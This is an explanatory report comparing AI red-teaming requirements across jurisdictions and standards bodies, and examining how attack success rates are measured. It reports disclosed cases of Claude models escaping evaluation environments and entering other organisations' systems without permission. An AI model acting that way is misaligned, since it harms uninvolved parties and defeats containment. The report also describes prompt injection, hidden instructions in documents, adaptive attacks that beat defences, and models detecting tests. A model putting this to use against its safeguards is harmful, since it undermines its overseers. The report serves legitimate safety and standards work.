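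Once the obligations for high-risk systems begin, providers will have to test their systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is closer to a pass mark than anything in Article 55, though the provider again chooses the threshold. The systems must also withstand attempts to manipulate them, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The Act doesn't use the words "adversarial testing" here, but a provider would probably have to attack the system to demonstrate this resistance. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and national authorities can check it afterwards.

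This would affect the bank if it used AI to decide who gets a loan. Its customer-service agent, which only answers questions about accounts, is not on the list.

The amendment also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither requires testing, but a company that wants to know whether users can get its image generator to produce such images will have to test it or pay someone else to.

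### Washington's orders and the 2026 Accord

The United States came closest to a federal rule on red-teaming in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines to enable developers to red-team their models, and NIST's glossary uses the order's definition of AI red-teaming. The order also used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their red-team tests.

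The order required companies to report red-teaming results but did not quite require them to do the testing. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. CGTN (2026) describes the order as a light-touch approach that relied heavily on voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that brought back part of the idea. It sets up a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, Newsday (2026) reports. Participation is voluntary for developers. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

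Biden's and Trump's orders both give the government a view of powerful models before the public gets them, which is why PPC Land calls their logic "structurally identical". However, Biden's order required companies to submit the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's lets government specialists examine a model themselves if the company agrees. Trump's approach could yield much better evidence about developers that cooperate, but it yields none about those that decline.

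The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, had already announced agreements with several leading developers on 5 May. EY, the accounting firm, notes that these provide access to models before release. It is less clear how the government conducts its reviews. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish the framework behind the June order. While the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether a month of government review involves a serious attempt to break the model, and a standards body could not turn the method into a standard.

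**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI in general.) Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
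- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

None of these layers requires anyone to attack the model. Mascellino's description would fit an auditor who tries to defeat a control to find out whether it works, but also one who only reads the company's policies and interviews its staff. Critics have complained that the Accord does not define a qualified auditor.

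The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino reports that Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. Mandatory testing would therefore need rules about containment as well as attacks, because a capable model under test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

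The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) quotes Trump describing the Accord as "almost like a constitution, in a way". The Accord has no enforcement clause, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

At first the commitments had no dates either. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording about the board's independent committee is softer, since the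 companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Those standards are also internal, so six companies may end up with six different sets. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

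A company breaks no law by missing a deadline. But if it falsely told the public that it had an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might act against it for deceiving consumers, as it has against companies that broke privacy promises. Announcing the delay honestly would avoid this.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI systems, with standardised and classified tests. Developers could not release their systems without taking part, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

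### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It places the most duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover how the developer uses outside evaluators and approaches national and international standards. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved.

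The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, but it doesn't require them to red-team their models. If a company's framework promises four weeks of red-teaming for each model and the company stops after two, it has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vaguer promises. The penalty is also small by European standards. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

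The framework clause gives standards bodies some influence over developers. If ISO and IEC publish their red-teaming guidance, a large developer in California will have to explain publicly how it approaches such international standards, though it may choose not to follow them.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of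 Financial Services oversees them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anyone who wants a testing standard has some reason to regret the loss of the clause on records. It would have produced a collection of repeatable test descriptions for a committee to work from, though it would not have prescribed a method.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They also need a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and they must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't mention adversarial testing. It lets the ministry specify how companies should carry out these duties, so the ministry could add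 red-teaming later without new legislation.

The sanctions are mild. The ministry can order a company that falls short to comply, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A company that can afford to train a model of this size probably has more to fear from the ministry's public criticism.

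China's rules, in force since August 2023, require a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260-003, a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, explains how to carry out the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate test uses questions that the service ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third test uses harmless questions, of which the service may refuse no more than 5%, so that a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

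A national standard replaced this document in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that wants permission to launch has little choice but to meet it. The regulator can also run its own tests before accepting a filing, and it can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

A government can require AI services to pass a test with set sample sizes and thresholds if it is willing to decide centrally what counts as a bad answer. China's list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights. The test is more like a benchmark than a red-team exercise, so a service could meet the 90% threshold and still give a prohibited answer every time a user persists. The 2024 document recommends updating the question bank about once a month, probably because a fixed set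 soon becomes outdated.

By contrast, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no testing duty and no penalties, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide is voluntary.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must test | Prescribed procedure | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider; Code signatories also use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Adversarial testing by law; quality rules in the voluntary Code; no official pass mark | European Commission, which can test the model itself | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
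| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider | Testing against thresholds that the provider sets in advance | Mostly the provider, then national authorities; outside assessors for some systems | Fines; removal from the market |
| US, order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; the government tests if the developer agrees | Unpublished as of September 2026 | Federal agencies | None for declining |
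| US, Accord of 29 September 2026 | Nobody by law; six companies promise controls and an outside auditor | None | The company's auditor and board committee | No legal penalty in the Accord |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody; large developers publish and follow their own framework | The developer's own | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody; large developers publish a framework | The developer's own | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
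| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 operations must assess risks | No adversarial test in the act; the ministry can specify methods | Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Question banks, sample sizes and pass marks | Cyberspace Administration of China | No launch; suspension of the service |

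## What do existing AI standards say about red-teaming?

No published international standard explains how to red-team an AI system. ISO and IEC are writing one, ISO/IEC 42119-7, but it will offer guidance rather than requirements, and its target date is December 2027. The strictest text from a standards body so far is a European security standard of December 2025, which requires companies to test AI systems before release but lets them decide nearly every detail of the test. Public AI institutes have written careful advice on benchmarks but have left red-teaming for later. Developers who need "standardised protocols" to comply with the EU's AI Act therefore have little to follow yet.

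### ISO/IEC 42119-7, the red-teaming project

ETRI, a South Korean research institute for electronics and telecommunications, proposed the project to ISO, and an ETRI researcher, Jeon Jong Hong, edits the text. ISO/IEC registered it as a technical specification on 15 April 2025, at stage 20.00, the code for newly registered work. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. At that stage, a working group is drafting the text and has not yet sent it to the full committee for comment.

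ETRI's target date is about four months before ISO's 36-month limit for the project. A technical specification saves some time because it needs only a two-thirds vote in the committee, without the wider vote among all national bodies. ISO then reviews it within three years and may turn it into a full standard. On that timetable, ISO may not publish a full international standard on red-teaming until about 2030.

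The public scope is a single paragraph and a short list. The document will define terms, help testers identify risks and attack routes, describe how to plan and carry out the exercise, set out procedures for documenting and reporting findings, and recommend how to fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle. It will be "technology-agnostic" and apply to every type of AI system. The same text therefore has to cover a bank's chat agent, which might be attacked with a cleverly worded message, a credit-scoring model, which might be attacked with a few altered figures, and a camera that reads road signs, which might be attacked with a sticker. Such a broad document can recommend that testers choose suitable attacks, but it can hardly list them.

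ETRI describes red-teaming as exploratory testing that looks for harmful or biased results as well as security holes. According to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*, such a test could, for example, catch a system that provides incorrect information or one whose protections a user can bypass.

The scope promises methods "aligned with ISO/IEC 29119 processes as appropriate". The second part of that older software-testing series describes test processes at three levels, and for the bank's customer-service agent they would work roughly like this:

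- At the organisational level, the bank writes a policy on when it tests and who is responsible.
- At the management level, somebody plans this particular exercise, monitors it and closes it with a report.
- At the level of the testing itself, the team designs its tests, sets up the environment, runs the tests and files an incident report when something goes wrong.

Ordinary software tests usually have an expected result. If a customer transfers €50, her balance should fall by €50. A red team adapts as it goes, so it can't write out all its cases in advance. The 29119 series allows for unscripted testing, and the words "as appropriate" allow further flexibility. Red-teaming should therefore be compatible with the older series, but it mainly gains help with planning and record-keeping. A general process for testing software wouldn't help the team think of hiding an instruction in a document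 that the agent will read later.

If the finished text of ISO/IEC 42119-7 follows its scope, the bank's exercise would look much like the one in the original example. The bank would also consider whether red-teaming is a suitable way to examine the risk of a leak, report the findings in the document's format, and decide when to repeat the exercise later in the agent's life. All of this would be advice, so the bank could test only once and still truthfully say it had used the document. Certification against ISO/IEC 42119-7 alone would mean very little, because an auditor needs requirements to check and the scope includes none.

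### The general testing document and Singapore's proposal

ISO/IEC published Part 2 of the same series, TS 42119-2, on 3 November 2025. It is also a technical specification, but it contains requirements as well as guidance. Many of the requirements come from the older software series, 29119. Part 2 lists that series' documents on test processes and test documentation as "normative references", which means that some or all of their content counts as requirements of Part 2.

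Part 2 adds tests of data quality and of the trained model to the usual software tests. ETRI names three that are specific to AI: bias testing, which looks for unfair results for particular groups; drift testing, which checks whether a model in use gets worse as the world changes; and adversarial testing. For the bank's agent, where a leak is the worst likely outcome, Part 2's risk-based approach should lead the tester to put more effort into adversarial testing than drift testing, though the tester decides how much more.

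Part 2 is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. ETRI therefore overstates its role, at least for Europe, in presenting it as supplying the verification and certification standards that the AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act need. An assessor could check whether the bank's testing process meets Part 2, but the agent might still leak even if the process passed. ETRI also reports that Part 2, which is an overview, took more than five years to produce.

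Another part, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* (ISO/IEC 42119-8), covers benchmarking and red-teaming for generative systems that take text and return text. Singapore presented the project in April 2026 when it hosted the AI committee's plenary meeting, but work was already under way, since Part 2 had listed the project five months earlier. Part 8 is at the same formal stage as the red-teaming project, although ISO/IEC notes that a working group has prepared a draft.

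Part 8 is narrower than the red-teaming project, but it is meant to contain requirements. Its proposal limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly do it this way. It excludes tampering with the training data (data poisoning) and model inversion, in which an attacker works out training data from the model's answers. SmartCitiesWorld described red-teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, which is closer to the kind of work the proposal excludes.

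Both of the bank's chosen attacks reach the model as text, so Part 8 would presumably cover them. But an assessment of input and output text could miss a weakness in the account-lookup tool, which the bank changed to fix the leak in the original example.

The proposal aims for consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, but it also rules out "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)". These aims conflict. One laboratory could send the agent 50 prompts and another 50,000, and both could conform, but the bank would learn little from their attack success rates about which of two agents is safer. Leaving out such details is still defensible, because a number that suits a banking agent might be absurd for a tool that summarises meeting notes, and a committee would need years to correct it.

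Part 8 could still turn some of the red-teaming guidance into requirements for chat systems. The proposal says that it builds on ISO/IEC 42119-7, and this could happen if the final text makes that document a normative reference. The guidance would remain advice for everyone else.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certified organisation

Companies that advertise ISO certification for AI usually mean ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with those risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

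An annex lists 38 controls, including one under which the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its systems and by what criteria. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. Neither the main text nor the annex requires red-teaming.

If the bank's test plan consists of two employees trying to trick the agent for an afternoon, a good auditor will ask whether that is enough, given the serious risk of leaks the bank has recorded. The bank might then improve the plan. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for testing that the auditor could enforce, and the auditor would not normally attack the agent. A certificate usually lasts three years, with annual check-ups, and the agent may run on several different models in that time. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers.

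### What ETSI's security standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the most demanding of the published documents. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, eight months after publishing an earlier version as a technical specification. It grew out of a voluntary British government code, and one of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That made it a national standard across ETSI's European membership, but it did not oblige any company to follow it, and it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

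The standard has 13 principles that run from design to disposal, and it assigns duties by role. A "Developer" creates or adapts a model or system, while a "System Operator" puts one into use. A bank that builds its agent around a rented model is both. Its main duties would be these:

1. Before building, the bank must assess the security risks and analyse the threats. The standard recommends that this analysis cover AI-specific attacks, and its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (finding out whether a given person's data was in the training set). Prompt injection, the bank's main concern, appears in the introduction but not among these examples.
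2. The bank must give the agent only the permissions on other systems that it needs. A lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's record satisfies this, and it would have prevented the leaks in the original example before any red team arrived.
3. It must re-run evaluations on the rented model, so the model developer's published results are not enough.
4. It must test the finished agent before deployment, as part of a security assessment.
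5. After launch it must keep logs of what the system and its users do. It should also treat a major update as a new version and test again.

If the bank bought the agent ready-made, the software company would have the Developer's duties, but the bank would still have to do its own testing before deployment, with the company's support. The bank would also have to investigate the company beforehand, and "should" make sure that the company follows the standard. EN 304 223 can therefore spread along supply chains without a law requiring it.

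ETSI's drafting rules forbid the word "must" and use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Testing is required, but using independent testers and sharing the findings with the operator are only recommended. The testing provisions don't mention red-teaming or require the tests to be adversarial. An afternoon of cursory testing could probably satisfy them if it was part of some kind of security assessment process.

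Another provision appears much stricter. Developers and System Operators "shall" ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. The bank could hardly show this without attacking its agent, so the provision comes close to requiring a red team. But the standard gives no measure for "withstand". An agent that leaks in 3% of attempts has not withstood the attacks in any ordinary sense, but probably no chat agent would meet such a strict reading. Elsewhere in the standard, ETSI tells companies to recognise that risk will remain after they have applied their controls, and lets operators weigh the cost of those controls against their own tolerance for risk. An assessor could therefore find support in the text for either passing or failing the bank.

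Somebody could offer certification against EN 304 223, since it contains requirements. The standard refers to a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, for help in assessing conformity. A certificate's usefulness would depend largely on whether that assessment includes actual attacks or only a check that a test report exists.

### Advice from public institutes

The US government's work has started with benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The draft appeared on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. The Center expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, but does not name red-teaming among them or give a date.

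Institutes from ten governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the network completed a document that the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first best-practice document. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it still cites as a draft.

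The Network wrote its advice for outside evaluators and excluded red-team testing, even the automated kind that only checks whether a model refuses. It also excluded tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These exclusions cover nearly everything the bank wants to know. The Network left these subjects out because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests that already exist. It may cover them in later publications.

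Some of the advice would still improve a red-team exercise. Evaluators should repeat each item, as the bank's team did, because a model's answers vary even at settings meant to keep them constant. They should record whether the model's safeguards were on. If another language model scores the answers, they should compare a sample of its judgements with human ones. They should also read transcripts, particularly of odd or failed runs, and look for signs that the model has detected the test.

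The advice on development data is that an evaluator who adjusts prompts to get the best performance from a model should do so on one set of questions and report results on another. A suggested starting point is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. For the same reason, the bank needs new attacks as well as the original 40 scenarios when it retests a repaired agent.

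Practitioners have published their own guidance without waiting for the standards bodies. In October 2026 OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which covers agents as well as models. Its eight-phase method runs from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and repair. A red team starting next week would probably find it more helpful than any formal standard. But national standards bodies have not voted on it as they do on ISO documents, so it is a less obvious choice for legislators who need a document to cite in a law.

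| Document | Status | Requirements or guidance | Can anyone be certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red-teaming | In drafting; target December 2027 | Guidance | Not meaningfully |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testing of AI | Published November 2025 | Both | In principle, for the test process |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative text systems | In drafting | Both planned | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Published December 2023 | Requirements, with guidance in annexes | Yes, organisations |
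| ETSI EN 304 223, security | Published December 2025 | Both | In principle |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmarks | Draft of January 2026 | Voluntary practices | No |
| International Network, automated evaluation | Published July 2026 | Guidance; excludes red-teaming | No |

### Effort, skill, pass marks and retesting

The bank could not learn from any of these documents whether its team's 1,000 attempts were enough, or whether 100 would have been. Singapore deliberately left quantities out of its proposal. The Network recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many test items an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size, but it does so for benchmarks, where the items are fixed. The published documents also set no minimum for the hours a red team spends thinking up attacks.

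The attackers' skill probably affects the result as much as their number of attempts. ETSI recommends independent testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems", which arguably covers both a newcomer with a downloaded list of attacks and a specialist who has broken into a dozen banking agents. The EU's Code of Practice is far more specific, citing doctorates and three years of experience, but it applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. If a bank hires the newcomer, who finds nothing, the report will look much like a specialist's report on a secure agent.

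No document contains a pass mark. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the bank sets its own criteria, under EN 304 223 it applies its own tolerance for risk, and the Network excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. After a test with a 3% leak rate, the bank could launch the agent without clearly breaching any of them. (AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, goes further than these documents in tying a certificate to adversarial tests.)

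ETSI recommends testing again after major updates but doesn't define "major", so the bank would have to decide whether a reworded set of hidden instructions counts. ETSI requires the bank to revisit its threat analysis whenever it adds or changes a setting, but the bank can do that without attacking the system. A rule based on the bank's own updates would also miss changes that other companies make without the bank's knowledge. The Network warns that companies that host models may alter their configuration in ways that change the model's behaviour and are hard to spot in overall scores.

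Continuous checking could catch some of them. In January, ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, for automated and ongoing conformity assessment of AI systems that keep changing. It argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient. The bank could likewise run its 40 known scenarios against the live agent every night. It would learn by morning if an old attack had started working again, but it would still need people to look for new ones.

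## Can red-teaming be written down as a repeatable test?

A standard can make red-teaming partly repeatable by fixing how a team plans its work, how much effort it puts in, what it records and how it reports the results. But two competent teams following the same standard would still try different attacks, and they might honestly report different attack success rates for the same system. The rate also depends on several choices unrelated to the system's safety.

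### Counting successes

In the original example, the bank's team found 30 leaks in 1,000 attempts and reported an attack success rate of 3%. It could also have reported 5%, because 2 of its 40 scenarios leaked at least once. Researchers call both figures the attack success rate. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, published rates usually count the attacker's goals rather than single attempts, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

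The number of attempts greatly affects whether an attack succeeds at least once. If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

The 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method of attacking a Llama 2 model succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. But their method drew 392 answers for each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method drew one. The Microsoft team likens this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

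The team then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers unusually random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published techniques had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60% on Llama 2.

The choice of requests also affects the rate. Chu and colleagues meant all 160 of their requests to break AI companies' usage rules, yet one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft team found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine gets a high attack success rate, even though none of those answers would clearly break the policy.

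### Deciding what counts as a success

Someone also has to judge each answer, and when there are thousands, researchers usually use software. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then ran eight automatic judges from this literature on the same answers.

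On the same 520 answers from a Llama 3 model, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at 5.0%. Most of the answers the stricter judge flagged were refusals, typically refusals to explain how to make a bomb or another weapon. The more lenient judge failed to flag many pieces of fake news. The two judges also gave opposite results on whether Llama 3 was safer than Llama 2, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant. A third judge graded answers from 1 to 5, which gave a success rate of 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

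The bank has an easier job, at least with full account numbers, because a short program can find them.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. In an example from the Microsoft paper, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge grades about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed failures on the other.

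The paper therefore sets two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate the same thing, so the attacker must have the same kind of goal, number of attempts and access in each case. The prompts and the judge must also measure it about equally well for each system. A standard could enforce both conditions if every laboratory used one fixed set of attacks, but red teams normally write their own, which would make enforcement difficult.

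### What a clean result allows

Suppose the bank repairs its agent and the next round of n independent attempts produces no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the upper limit on the leak rate with 95% confidence.

| Clean independent attempts | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks still possible per million uses |
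|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

These limits hold only if the attempts resemble what the agent will meet in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. The prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

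The attempts also have to be independent, and the bank's were not. With the same 3% chance of a leak in every run, about 53% of the scenarios would have leaked at least once in 25 runs. Only 5% did, because runs of the same scenario mostly succeed or fail together.

Kaur corrects for this with a formula from survey statistics, dividing the number of attempts by 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. In the bank's first round ρ was about 0.8, so its 1,000 attempts carried about as much information as 50 independent ones. If the clean second round was equally repetitive, the upper limit is closer to 6% than 0.3%. The correction is only a rough guide, but it suggests the bank would learn more from 500 scenarios run twice than from 40 scenarios run 25 times.

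### Attackers who learn

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. A real attacker reads the agent's refusal and changes the next message, so his chance of success tends to rise with each attempt. OpenAI measured this effect while developing GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in a sequence where the model could see earlier results. The sequential attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. A bank that measures p with independent attempts and puts it into the formula will therefore underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

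Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, and a second trial requires another team to start from scratch.

One trial can still be strong evidence if the campaign breaks bad systems much more often than acceptable ones. Suppose a ten-day campaign breaks 90% of unacceptably leaky agents but only 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable agent is then nine times as likely as a leaky one to survive it. By Kaur's calculation, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list without a failure to give equally strong evidence that it fails once in 2,000 attempts rather than once in 1,000. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable agents, an acceptable agent is only 1.5 times as likely as a leaky one to survive, so survival is weak evidence.

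To estimate these chances, testers need a system they know is faulty. The bank already has one, the version of its agent from before the repair. If a new team spends ten days on that version and finds nothing, the team's failure to break the repaired version isn't reassuring. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

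*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks. It tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Another let through about three quarters of attacks, and 95% once the attacker had full knowledge of its design, so a test report has to state what the attackers knew.

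### Two large competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts such events, ran in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and others. It reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, which is 3.4% of attempts. The organisers give an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions rather than attempts. Participants also broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour, a success rate of 100% by that measure.

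A second competition, in late 2025, required attackers to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or 3.2%. The difference between 3.4% and 3.2% doesn't measure how much agents improved, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success were all different.

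Comparisons between models are more reasonable within the second competition. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. But they chose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The 0.5% is also less reassuring than it looks, because attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

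Two other findings make it harder to write a repeatable procedure. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, so the data showed no natural stopping point. And when the organisers replayed successful attacks against the same model, many failed, so a second laboratory could follow the first one's records exactly and still not reproduce a real leak on its first try.

### People and machines

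A standard might specify whether people or automated systems do the attacking, but the evidence on which is more effective has changed quickly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the participants in their human competition collectively succeeded every time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for humans.

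Both comparisons were uneven. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated tool with the best efforts of more than 500 competition participants. In the OpenAI comparison, GPT-Red could practice every attack on the target model, whereas the people had spread their effort over 13 models. Wallace and colleagues warn that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. For now, standards bodies would be wise to require both human and automated red-teaming, without naming a tool.

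### Updates, test recognition and training to the test

**Models change after the test.** Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same successful attacks against two generations of Google's model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This update reduced the success rate, but an update can also introduce a new weakness, and a certificate for the old version wouldn't show it.

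The usual remedy is to list the events that trigger a new test. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application. Besides replaying its known attacks, the bank could hire a team for a new campaign when it changes the model, the tools or the agent's permissions. It could also do this at a fixed interval, in case its supplier has changed something without telling it.

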